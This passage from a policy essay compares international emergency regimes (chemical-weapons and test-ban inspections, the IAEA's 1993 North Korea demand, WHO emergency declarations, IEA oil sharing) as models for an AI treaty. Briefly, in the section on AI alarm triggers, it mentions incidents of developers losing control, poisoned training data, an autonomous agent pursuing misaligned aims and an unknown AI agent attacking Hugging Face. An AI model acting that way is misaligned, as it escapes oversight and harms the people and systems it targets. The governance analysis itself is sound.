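The two successes were easier cases, because an internationally recognised president asked for help, a stronger neighbour was willing to provide it, and the opponents were weak. In Africa Defense Forum's *ECOWAS Takes Action, Sends Message to Thwart Benin Coup* (2026), the analyst Paul Melly says that conditions in Benin favoured force more than in earlier coups. Advance consent matters most when the people in control refuse to let anyone in, but nobody has yet used force on the basis of treaty consent alone. The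 Gambia comes closest because Jammeh still held the capital, although Barrow's request gave the troops another justification.

Some of this restraint may have been wise. The genocide that officials feared in Burundi did not happen, although by September 2016 as many as 1,115 people had died and more than 300,000 had fled. The International Crisis Group thought that the threat of a force had arguably helped to curb the worst abuses. An invasion of Niger could have started a regional war. The leaders' second thoughts were useful if they prevented interventions that would have done more harm than good, but the fear of setting a precedent suggests that some leaders were protecting themselves.

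An AI treaty could avoid part of the problem for milder measures. Suppose country B agrees in advance that an international body may order dangerous systems on its territory to be disconnected. If B's government has to send in the police to do this, it can hesitate as the African presidents did. B could instead pass a law requiring its cloud companies to disconnect a server as soon as the body notifies them. Then nobody would have to volunteer troops, and B could no longer keep the system running merely by delaying. It would have to repeal the law or order the companies to ignore the notice.

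## Arms inspections: voting to start and voting to stop

An arms inspection does far less damage than an invasion, so governments have less reason to refuse one. Three sets of rules let an international body inspect a suspected site at short notice. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a requested inspection goes ahead unless there is a vote to stop it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996 but not yet in force, requires a vote before an inspection can start. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, the director general demands the inspection and the board decides whether to back the demand. The chemical weapons rule is the most permissive of the three, but no state has ever used it.

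### Challenge inspections

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member state. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), the request goes to the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and to its Executive Council of 41 states. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Stopping it takes three quarters of all Council members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Because 31 governments would have to instruct their ambassadors and agree within those 12 hours, the Council would probably block only an absurd request.

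Getting inspectors into the site takes much longer than the vote. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the accused state can reject the accuser's boundary around the site and propose a wider one. It has 36 hours after the inspectors land to take them there, and the two sides may then negotiate the boundary for another 72. A state that uses all this time can keep inspectors out for four and a half days. Meanwhile, it must record the vehicles leaving the site, and inspectors can examine departing traffic once they arrive, but people and their private cars may leave unsearched.

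Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with the state over what they may see, under a system called *managed access*. The state may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, limit what laboratories test for and let inspectors choose only a certain number of buildings to inspect. It may also log off its computers, which would make an inspection of an AI data centre almost pointless. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it has hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons.

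### Test-ban inspections

Under the test-ban treaty, if monitoring stations recorded a tremor that could be an earthquake, a mining blast or an underground nuclear explosion, inspectors would go to find out which. At least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must vote for the inspection, according to the treaty text published by the CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force. The state requesting the inspection and the state to be inspected may join the discussion but not vote.

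| Stage | Challenge inspection | Test-ban inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Accused state receives the request | At least 12 hours before inspectors land | Within 6 hours of the request |
| Accused state explains itself | No separate stage | Within 72 hours of being asked |
| Council decides | Within 12 hours; three quarters can stop it | Within 96 hours; 30 of 51 must approve it |
| Inspectors land | As soon as possible | Within 6 days of the request |
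| Inspectors start work at the site | At the boundary within 36 hours of landing; inside within 108 | Within 72 hours of landing |
| Longest inspection | 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more | 60 days, or 130 with an extension |
| Penalty for an abusive request | Accuser may have to pay part of the cost | Accuser may have to pay for preparations, and may lose for a time its right to request inspections or sit on the Council |

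The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* sets the limit of 72 hours after landing, so inspectors would start work within nine days of a request. They would normally get access to buildings only after they had submitted a progress report, due within 25 days of the Council approving the inspection, and the Council had let it continue.

The accused state could also declare up to 50 square kilometres off limits, in separate sites of no more than four square kilometres each. Inspectors could look into these sites from the edge, and a few could enter if they showed that they could not do their work from outside. The state would keep the final say on access. An inspection area can cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, according to FAS's *Part II On-Site Inspections*, so the restricted sites could take up only a twentieth of the largest possible area. But a guilty state would choose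 sites that covered what it wanted to hide.

### One council, two results

Suppose a council of 51 members considers an inspection, and 25 vote for it, 20 vote against and 6 abstain. Under the test-ban rule, an inspection needs 30 votes in favour, so the council refuses it even though more members support it than oppose it. Under the chemical weapons rule, the inspection goes ahead unless at least three quarters of the council, or 39 members, vote to stop it, so the 20 opponents cannot block it.

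An abstention works as a vote against the inspection under the test-ban rule and as a vote for it under the chemical weapons rule. This matters because many governments would rather offend neither the accuser nor the accused. A request fails under the test-ban rule if 22 members oppose it or abstain, and survives under the chemical weapons rule if 13 members support it or abstain.

Under Weitzman's rule for choosing a majority, described in the first section, requiring 30 of 51 votes for a test-ban inspection makes sense if a needless inspection is about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Letting a challenge inspection proceed unless three quarters object makes sense if a needless inspection is only a third as bad as a wrongful refusal. The stricter rule for test-ban inspections is reasonable to the extent that they are more burdensome. A challenge inspection occupies a single site for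 a few days, while a test-ban inspection could put 40 foreigners with instruments in a large stretch of countryside for four months. The number 30 also reflects bargaining, since China had wanted a two-thirds majority.

Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection that is under way continues unless members vote to stop it. After the inspectors' progress report, a majority of all members, 26 of the 51, has 72 hours to vote to end the inspection. The council in the example would therefore let an inspection continue even though it would have refused to start it. New steps, such as drilling or extending the inspection beyond 60 days, need 26 votes in favour.

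### Why no state has asked

In more than 29 years, no state has requested a challenge inspection, so the OPCW's Council has never voted on whether to stop one. States have still accused others of using chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considers the case for a request after the April 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, which killed about 43 people and injured more than 500. In FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from October 2026, Britain accused Russia of repeatedly using Novichok nerve agents and of systematically using toxic chemicals in Ukraine, but it did not ask to inspect a Russian site.

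The threat of inspection may have deterred cheating in some countries, so that nobody needed to carry it out, but this is hard to check because nobody can count the weapons programmes that governments never started. The threat did not work well in Syria. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reported in January 2026 that Syria had declared 26 sites, but that more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme. Inspectors can now visit such sites because rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government lets them in.

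States also have milder options. They can ask another member for an explanation, which is due within ten days, or ask the OPCW for technical help, as Britain did after the Novichok poisonings in Salisbury in 2018. At the OPCW's conference in November 2026, Britain praised Ukraine's own investigation of Russian chemical attacks and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

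These methods suit cases where someone has already used a chemical weapon, because investigators can examine the victims and the place of the attack. A challenge inspection requires the accuser to name a site, if possible with exact coordinates. Britain could have had strong evidence from Salisbury without knowing which Russian building to search. Milder methods are less useful against a hidden stockpile, or when they depend on the suspect's cooperation. For example, Britain asked Sudan to complete a national investigation into alleged chemical attacks, although the United States had accused Sudan's government of carrying them out.

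Another deterrent is the risk of public embarrassment if inspectors find nothing. In 1993, before the Convention took effect, the United States alleged that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. A challenge inspection could end the same way even if the accusation was true, because the accused government would have several days to move the evidence. The accuser would then have revealed some of its intelligence and given a guilty government a result to cite as evidence of its innocence.

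Finally, the accused state could respond with a request of its own. The voting rule that makes it hard to block an inspection of Russia makes it just as hard to block a Russian request to inspect a British or American laboratory. This may be the weakness of a permissive rule, since a government that cannot count on the Council to stop a spiteful request has a reason not to make the first one. The evidence for this is thin, because governments rarely explain why they did not make a request. But fear of retaliation would help explain why states with good intelligence and many enemies have been as cautious as everyone else.

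### North Korea, 1993

The IAEA's rules put the decision to ask in the hands of an official. Under the safeguards agreement quoted in IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency may seek a *special inspection* if a state's information is not adequate for the agency to do its job. The steps have no fixed deadlines:

1. The agency and the state consult immediately.
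2. The agency may obtain access to additional places "in agreement with" the state.
3. If they disagree, the board can declare access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to provide it without delay, even if arbitration is under way.
4. If the state still refuses, the board can find it in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council.

The articles on special inspections contain no detailed rules on managed access and no penalty for an abusive demand. The state's main protection is that inspectors need its agreement to enter. The board's part in the procedure is to vote to start an inspection. It has 35 members and takes most decisions by simple majority.

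North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The following month it declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's analyses suggested there had been several operations. Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, told the Security Council that the declared plutonium and the declared waste were like two gloves that did not match (IAEA, 1993). Some plutonium was missing from the declaration, but the agency could not tell from the samples whether it was grams or kilograms.

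In September 1992, North Korea let two officials into a building at its Nyongbyon nuclear centre. They were told the building had one storey. Satellite pictures from another government later showed that builders had put in a lower floor, which looked designed for nuclear waste and was now hidden by landscaping. Other pictures showed workers covering a second suspected waste site with earth, erasing the road to it and planting trees. Plutonium is easy to hide, but Blix explained that producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

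Blix began by asking for an informal visit, which the agency thought would be easier for North Korea to accept. The agency had never demanded a special inspection of an undeclared site. After two months of meetings and cables, North Korea still had not granted access. It said that the sites were military and objected to the agency's use of intelligence from a third party. The agency replied that its own samples had raised the doubts, and that putting military equipment on a site did not exempt it from inspection.

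On 9 February 1993, Blix formally demanded access to both sites. The board examined the satellite pictures in a closed session and on 25 February, without a vote, declared access essential and urgent. On 10 March North Korea replied that it could not consider receiving inspectors while the United States and South Korea were holding a military exercise and North Korea was in a "state of semi-war". Two days later it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. Blix answered that the safeguards agreement remained in force until the withdrawal took effect. North Korea still refused access, and on 1 April the board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council.

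On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply, but imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, as WISE International reported. It then allowed limited inspections, but never of the two sites. A 1994 deal with Washington froze its plutonium production and postponed the question of its past activities. That deal collapsed in the crisis described in Disarmament Diplomacy's *North Korea Turns Its Back on NPT in Spiralling Diplomatic Confrontation* (2003). In January 2003 North Korea revived its old notice of withdrawal, claimed that only one day of the notice period remained, and left the treaty. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

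The demand was not the only possible reason North Korea moved to leave the treaty. The government also blamed the military exercise, and it may have planned to leave once inspectors came close to the missing plutonium. Without the demand, it might have stayed in the treaty and kept the plutonium hidden. The confrontation also led to a freeze that lasted about eight years. But the demand never got inspectors into the two buildings, and no board vote could have changed that.

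### Who asks, and what happens after a refusal

The IAEA used its slower procedure within a year of its first inspections in North Korea, while no one has ever used the OPCW's faster one. A permissive voting rule is therefore not enough to start an inspection. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, was probably freer to request one than a government would have been, because the IAEA had no weapons sites that North Korea could demand to inspect in return, and its laboratory results made a false accusation less likely.

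One case is weak evidence, and officials can hesitate too. After Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, the IAEA spent years asking for more information and access without demanding a special inspection. Its board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011. The agency had already seen North Korea refuse such a demand and give notice of withdrawal without facing sanctions from the Security Council. Requiring a vote to stop an inspection can keep a council from blocking a request, but it doesn't make the request worth the risk if the accused state can refuse.

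## The World Health Organization: an official who can declare an emergency

The IAEA's director general could demand an inspection of North Korea, but needed the backing of the agency's board. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, can declare an international health emergency without any government's vote. Some proposals for AI borrow from this design, in which one official can declare an emergency within days but nobody is required to act on the declaration.

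### From a report to a declaration

The International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, set the rules. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) contains the latest changes. Each state should be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours. If the event may be an international emergency, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

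One case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza is always enough. For other events, officials ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread across borders?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO.

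A government may prefer not to disclose a health risk, so WHO can also use press reports and other unofficial sources. It first asks the state concerned about these reports, and the state has 24 hours to reply with what it knows. If the state declines WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share its information with other governments.

The director-general then decides whether the event is a *public health emergency of international concern*, meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. If the affected state and the director-general cannot agree within 48 hours, the director-general consults a committee of experts. The state may put its case to the committee but may not ask it to postpone the meeting. The committee advises, and the director-general, who also chooses its members, makes the final decision.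 The director-general therefore has standing authority with a duty to consult, and the decision cannot deadlock because one person makes it.

After a declaration, the director-general issues *temporary recommendations* on matters such as screening, quarantine and trade. The Regulations define these as "non-binding advice". They lapse after three months unless the director-general extends them. A state may go further than WHO recommends. If its measures delay travellers or goods for more than 24 hours, it must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours and review the measures within three months. WHO can ask it to reconsider, but cannot penalise it for refusing.

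A declaration is only a warning on the ladder of measures in the first section. States probably let one official make it because it commits them to so little.

### Four declarations

| Outbreak | Committee's view | Declaration | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | In favour, 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | Overreaction |
| Ebola in West Africa | Unanimously in favour, 6–7 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | Months of delay |
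| COVID-19 | Split, 22–23 January 2020; almost unanimously in favour, 30 January | 30 January 2020 | A week's delay |
| Mpox | Against, 23 June 2022; nine against and six in favour, 21 July | 23 July 2022 | Overruling the experts |

Margaret Chan, then director-general, declared the H1N1 emergency on the day the committee first met, and announced a pandemic in June 2009. Several governments had vaccine contracts that took effect once WHO announced a pandemic, so the announcement cost them a lot of money even though WHO had not ordered them to do anything. The virus was milder than many had feared, and in 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear. Critics also objected that WHO had kept most committee members' names secret while some of its advisers had ties to drug companies. An independent review in 2011 found no wrongdoing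 but criticised the secrecy.

Even with hindsight, it is hard to say whether WHO overreacted. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers later estimated that the virus killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year.

Five years later, Chan faced the opposite complaint, that she had acted too slowly. Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, and she declared an emergency in August, when almost 1,000 people had died. The committee unanimously supported the declaration at its first meeting, but WHO had taken more than four months to call that meeting. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press showed that officials had discussed a declaration in June and worried about angering the affected countries and damaging their economies. Some observers also thought the criticism over H1N1 had made WHO cautious. An official with standing authority can hesitate for the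 same reasons as a voting body.

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who succeeded Chan in 2017, waited for the committee's support before declaring an emergency over COVID-19. Between its two meetings in January 2020, confirmed cases rose from about 580 to more than 7,800. A week's deliberation can do great harm when a threat grows that fast. But an independent panel found in 2021 that many governments had done little in the month after the declaration, so an earlier declaration might not have changed much.

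Tedros declared the mpox emergency against the view of most of the committee. If the declaration had needed a simple majority, it would have failed. The chemical weapons rule in the previous section would have allowed it, since 12 of the 15 members would have had to object to block it. The emergency ended in May 2023. Cases had fallen over the months after the declaration as people at risk got vaccinated and changed their behaviour, but it is hard to tell how much the declaration contributed to this.

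### A second level of alarm

After COVID-19, WHO's members added a higher level, the *pandemic emergency*. It applies only to an infectious disease that is spreading widely among states, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require rapid, coordinated action by whole governments and societies. The director-general decides whether an outbreak meets these conditions, but gains no power to give orders if it does.

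The members adopted the change on 1 June 2024, and it took effect on 19 September 2025. Amendments to the Regulations bind every state that does not reject them by a deadline. This resembles a vote to stop, except that a state can opt out of an amendment but cannot block it for others.

The United States did so in July 2025. A year earlier, its State Department had praised the amendments for fully respecting national sovereignty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., health secretary in the next administration, wrongly objected that they would let WHO order lockdowns. WHO's recommendations remained advice. In 2022 some governments had proposed deleting the word "non-binding" from the definition of these recommendations, but the final text kept it. The dispute suggests that even a purely advisory AI body might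 not avoid fights over sovereignty.

The United States had also given notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO altogether. CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026) reported that the notice period had expired, that the United States still owed about $260 million in dues, and that WHO had not confirmed the withdrawal. WHO's budget had shrunk by about 21%.

### Ebola in 2026: declaring first and consulting later

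On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before a committee had met. WHO (2026) acknowledged that no director-general had done this before. Tedros consulted the two countries' health ministers first. WHO's formal declaration, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), lists evidence including eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in one Congolese province, plus two confirmed cases in Uganda's capital. The outbreak did not qualify as a pandemic emergency.

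The Regulations are unclear on whether Tedros could skip the committee. Under one paragraph of Article 12, the director-general must seek the committee's views on recommendations once the affected states agree there is an emergency, which suggests that the declaration can come first. But another paragraph lists the committee's advice among the things the director-general must consider before deciding.

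The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the declaration, so any defect lasted two days. The committee endorsed the decision retroactively, but the director-general had chosen its members. Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* quotes the committee's aim as "to support the decision and decide whether this is a public health emergency". A committee that wants to support a decision is not the best judge of it. Still, people could have died if the director-general had waited, and reversing the warning after two days would have done little harm.

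WHO advised all countries against closing borders or restricting travel and trade, because travellers would switch to unmonitored crossings. The next day, a US order took effect that barred entry to certain foreigners who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, according to CDC's *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States*. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) reported that the declaration had prompted governments to tighten their travel rules, and that the United States had extended its ban to permanent residents. Congo's health minister called such bans discriminatory and unsupported by science, though he admitted his country's initial response had been inadequate (The Washington Times, 2026).

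A warning can therefore lead to harm that the official who issued it advised against and cannot prevent. That harm also gives the next government with an outbreak a reason to report it late. An AI treaty would have the same problem if a country could expect its neighbours to cut their network links with it after it reported a rogue system on its servers.

The early declaration did not contain the epidemic. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November. Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* reports that infections and deaths had risen about twice as fast as in the first six months of the West African epidemic, in which WHO declared an emergency much later. The virus had circulated for some time before anyone detected it, and there was no approved vaccine. People attacked health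 workers, and some staff had gone unpaid since August. Perhaps more people would have died without the early alarm, but as in Rwanda, much of the delay occurred outside the formal decision.

### Whether emergency powers shrink again

WHO's power to declare emergencies began as improvisation. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, it advised travellers to avoid Toronto and several other places without clear authority under its rules. Canada protested, and WHO withdrew the advice on Toronto within a week. In 2005 its members added the power to issue such advice to the Regulations, along with the expert committee and the three-month limit. In Kreuder-Sonnen's terms, described in the first section, this was a ratchet, though the members attached conditions when they made the power permanent.

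Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the outcome depends largely on who makes the more convincing case about whether the measures were necessary and proportionate, the organisation's defenders or its critics. SARS was over within months, which made WHO's measures easy to defend. After H1N1, its critics had better arguments, and WHO began publishing the names of committee members. The director-general kept the power to declare emergencies but had to use it more openly.

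J. Benton Heath, a legal scholar who wrote about WHO after the West African epidemic, treats its emergency role as real power that needs legal controls. The vaccine contracts of 2009 support that view, because governments had made WHO's announcement the trigger for their own obligations, even though it could not bind anyone by itself.

The three-month limit is a weak control because the same official who issues temporary recommendations can extend them. The Regulations also forbid extending them beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration, but WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still issuing temporary recommendations on it in late 2025. Under Ackerman's proposal of a larger majority for each renewal, extensions would have needed other people's agreement. The Regulations allow *standing recommendations* for long-term risks, with no fixed time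 limit. Tedros issued some for COVID-19 when that emergency ended, but set an end date for them.

### What should trigger an AI alarm

An AI version of the Regulations would need an equivalent of the smallpox rule, a short list of events so dangerous that one case is enough. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up such a list as part of a set of eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response:

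1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is it within scope? Existing exclusions, such as military uses, apply.
3. Did AI help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? Any of these means immediate escalation.
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. Has it done a recognised type of harm, at one of the top two levels of severity?
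6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Would permanent damage in one jurisdiction affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness affecting other systems or countries?

The third criterion is a *pre-harm trigger*, which applies whether or not anyone has suffered harm. Gomez and colleagues consider it justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the eventual damage. The theft of model weights is a good example. The developer may notice the theft but will not see what the thief does with the model, and cannot recall the copies.

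A rule that waits for proven harm misses these cases. Gomez and colleagues point out that under California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or damage follows. The EU's AI Act also mostly requires harm. In the cost formula, waiting for proof makes d, the share of the harm that occurs before anyone acts, close to one. Prior approval and standing authority would then be equally useless, because neither process would start until most of the harm had occurred.

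Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents, with these results:

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored cyber-espionage; sexual or other deepfakes made without consent; psychological harm from chatbots; an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence; poisoned training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an autonomous agent pursuing misaligned aims |
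| Discard (3) | Military targeting; a failure to pass on a credible warning; an alleged terrorist plot using ricin, a poison |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear. The deepfakes and the psychological harm also met the criteria, but only when many smaller cases were counted together.

The ricin result is troubling, because a discarded incident is treated as needing no international response. The third criterion covers help with such weapons and the eighth covers near misses, so either might have applied. The plot may have been discarded because an alleged plot fails the first question if nobody has yet shown that AI contributed. The trigger meant to work before harm would then have to wait for proof of causation, which may take investigators weeks. States must report a possible health emergency "irrespective of origin or source", and an AI rule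 could likewise put the immediate triggers before the question about causation.

The immediate trigger did not apply to the misaligned agent either, although that was the test's loss-of-control case. An alert may have been the right response, but whether the trigger applies depends heavily on what counts as losing control. The test also used ten incidents chosen to cover known risks, so it is better evidence about missed threats than about false alarms. Measuring false alarms would require running the criteria on many harmless incidents.

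Some harms happen all the time and in many countries, so a rule based on severity and spread would produce an endless emergency, as with polio. For example, OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal range for such harms and escalating when their rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way.

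### Chinese emergency plans and a joint response

China has gone further than most countries in treating AI as a possible source of national emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidance for providers of generative AI, updated in September 2025, sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. It divides the response into the same four phases as Chinese law on other disasters: prevention, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery.

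Zhang and colleagues think the first two phases need more work because existing measures mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require developers to test for dangerous abilities and to commit in advance to safety measures that take effect at set thresholds. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, already has "yellow lines" that call for more oversight and "red lines" that can lead to restrictions on further development or release. These thresholds, like the smallpox rule, can apply before anyone is hurt. Unlike WHO, the Chinese government could also compel its companies to act on them.

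Other countries cannot tell from a national plan when to worry. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, proposes a framework centred on the United Nations that includes joint responses to emergencies. Its co-leads work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, and its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. The report cites an EU count of 11,079 cyberattacks in the year to June 2024, of which 322 affected several member states. An international body that received every report would therefore spend most of its time on incidents that one country could handle, unless it had a filter like WHO's four questions.

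Countries would also have to use the same criteria to decide which incidents to report. Zhang and colleagues describe a 24-hour reporting deadline in California for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a 72-hour deadline for safety incidents under New York's RAISE Act. The EU's code of practice for AI companies allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. China classifies incidents into its own four levels. The US-China incident channel has no published threshold, so China could treat an incident as an emergency when the US considers it too minor for a call.

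WHO's power to follow up unofficial reports might be worth more than a common scale. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an unknown AI agent had attacked it, an AI body with the same power could have asked the United States for an explanation within 24 hours. The government did not have one, but it could have asked the leading developers to search their logs that day. OpenAI found the evidence four days later. The attack was over by then, but if a system were still spreading, those four days could matter.

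## The International Energy Agency: emergency oil sharing by states and companies

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an organisation of mostly oil-importing countries. Unlike WHO's director-general, the IEA's staff can trigger binding duties to cut fuel consumption and share oil, unless an overwhelming majority of members votes to stop them. Oil companies would do most of the practical work. Nobody has ever activated this scheme, although members have jointly released oil from their emergency stocks six times.

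The founders had in mind the crisis of 1973–74, when Arab producers cut their output and embargoed the United States and the Netherlands. According to the IEA's official history, a single member could have blocked a joint response through the OECD, which required unanimity. The 1974 treaty therefore left the first decision to officials.

### The trigger and the sharing formula

Under the treaty, whose current text appears in Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, each member must hold reserves equal to 90 days of net oil imports and have a plan ready for reducing consumption. The emergency measures depend on how much oil is missing, compared with average consumption over four recent quarters:

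| Loss of supply | Duty of members |
|---|---|
| At least 7% for the group | Each cuts consumption by 7%, and they share the available oil |
| At least 12% for the group | Each cuts consumption by 10%, and they share the available oil |
| More than 7% for one country | That country bears the first 7%, and the others make up the rest |

A loss that the staff can "reasonably" expect counts as well as one that has already happened.

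Suppose the members normally consume 100 units of oil a day and lose 10. Each must cut consumption by 7%, which brings the group down to 93 units. Only 90 are available, so the members take the other 3 from their reserves, in proportion to the reserves each must hold. A country that normally consumes 10 units and must hold a tenth of the reserves may consume 9.3. It takes 0.3 from its own reserves and has a right to a supply of 9. If an embargo has left it with 7, other members must send it 2. Its consumption then falls by 7%, the same as every other member's, although the embargo cut its supply by 30%.

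A country that had neglected its reserves would still receive only 9 units, because its share is calculated as if those stocks existed. The treaty has no formal penalties, but under this rule the country would have to absorb the shortfall itself.

### How hard it is to stop

The procedure has four steps:

1. The secretariat, the IEA's permanent staff, consults oil companies and finds that the loss has reached a trigger.
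2. A committee of government officials meets within 48 hours to check the data, and reports within another 48.
3. The Governing Board, on which every member sits, meets within 48 hours of receiving the report. It then has 48 hours to stop the measures, limit them or change the timetable.
4. If it does none of these, members must carry out the measures within 15 days.

These deadlines add up to 23 days. The IEA's history gives a worst case of 24 days and says the process would probably be faster in a real emergency.

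The 2022 text lists 30 voting countries. Each has three general votes, and they share another 100 votes according to how much oil they consume. The United States has 45 of the 190 combined votes, Japan 17 and Luxembourg 3. To stop a group-wide activation, opponents need at least 114 of the combined votes (60%) and 68 of the 90 general votes, which requires at least 23 countries.

Suppose 22 countries, including the United States, Japan and every other large consumer, vote to stop the measures. They hold 166 combined votes, or 87% of the total. The other eight countries are Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania, Luxembourg, New Zealand and Portugal, which consume too little oil to have any consumption votes. The measures still go ahead, because the 22 opponents have only 66 general votes, two fewer than they need. The other eight don't have to vote, since abstaining has the same effect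 as voting for the measures. When the oil is for one stricken country, stopping the measures takes 27 of the 30 countries, so that country and any three others can keep them in force.

Similarly, once the secretariat finds that the shortage has eased, the measures lapse unless a special majority votes to keep them. No single member can prolong them the way a permanent member of the Security Council can prolong sanctions that have no end date.

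All this depends on a finding by the secretariat. A country that thinks it qualifies can ask for one, and if the secretariat has not made it within 72 hours, the country can take its case to the board. The measures then start only if the board approves them with 60% of the combined votes and at least half of the general votes cast. The United States, Japan, Germany and France could together block that approval, but they would fall far short of the votes needed to stop measures that the secretariat had set in motion. The treaty therefore contains both a vote to start and a vote to stop, and a few officials determine which one applies.

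The officials also have more discretion than the 7% figure suggests. In a letter of June 1980, the IEA's executive director, Ulf Lantzke, told members that the scheme was for wars, natural disasters and politically or economically motivated export cuts, not for strikes, ordinary market fluctuations or shortages that would soon end anyway. Someone therefore has to judge a shortage's cause and likely length as well as its size.

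### What the companies do

Governments learned in 1973 that they could not redirect oil themselves, because oil companies had the data, the tankers, the refineries and much of the oil. By the mid-1990s about forty companies, handling an estimated 70% of international oil supply, had agreed to report to the IEA in an emergency. Some would also send supply experts to Paris. These experts would stay on their employers' payrolls but answer only to the agency.

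Companies would first rearrange their own deliveries, knowing which countries were short. If that was not enough, the IEA would ask for offers, match suppliers with buyers and approve each deal. Prices would be based on comparable market transactions. If the offers still fell short, governments would order companies to deliver. The treaty binds governments but does not apply directly to companies, so governments can compel companies only under national law.

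Oil companies faced two legal risks in sharing oil during an emergency. Competitors that coordinate their supplies may break US antitrust law, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses. A company that diverts a tanker also breaks its contract with the original customer. In Federal Register (1998), the US government acknowledged that companies faced both risks when they acted at governments' request. Some companies stayed out of the IEA's early preparations until US and European authorities had dealt with the legal problem.

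Congress did so in 1975 with section 252 of the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under the title *International voluntary agreements*. Companies may draw up a joint plan, which the attorney general must approve and can later revoke. A full-time federal employee must attend every meeting held to develop the plan or carry it out, and the companies must keep full records. A company that is sued has a defence if it shows that it followed the rules and that its action was in the plan or within the plan's "reasonable contemplation". The company loses that defence if the plaintiff proves that it meant to injure competition.

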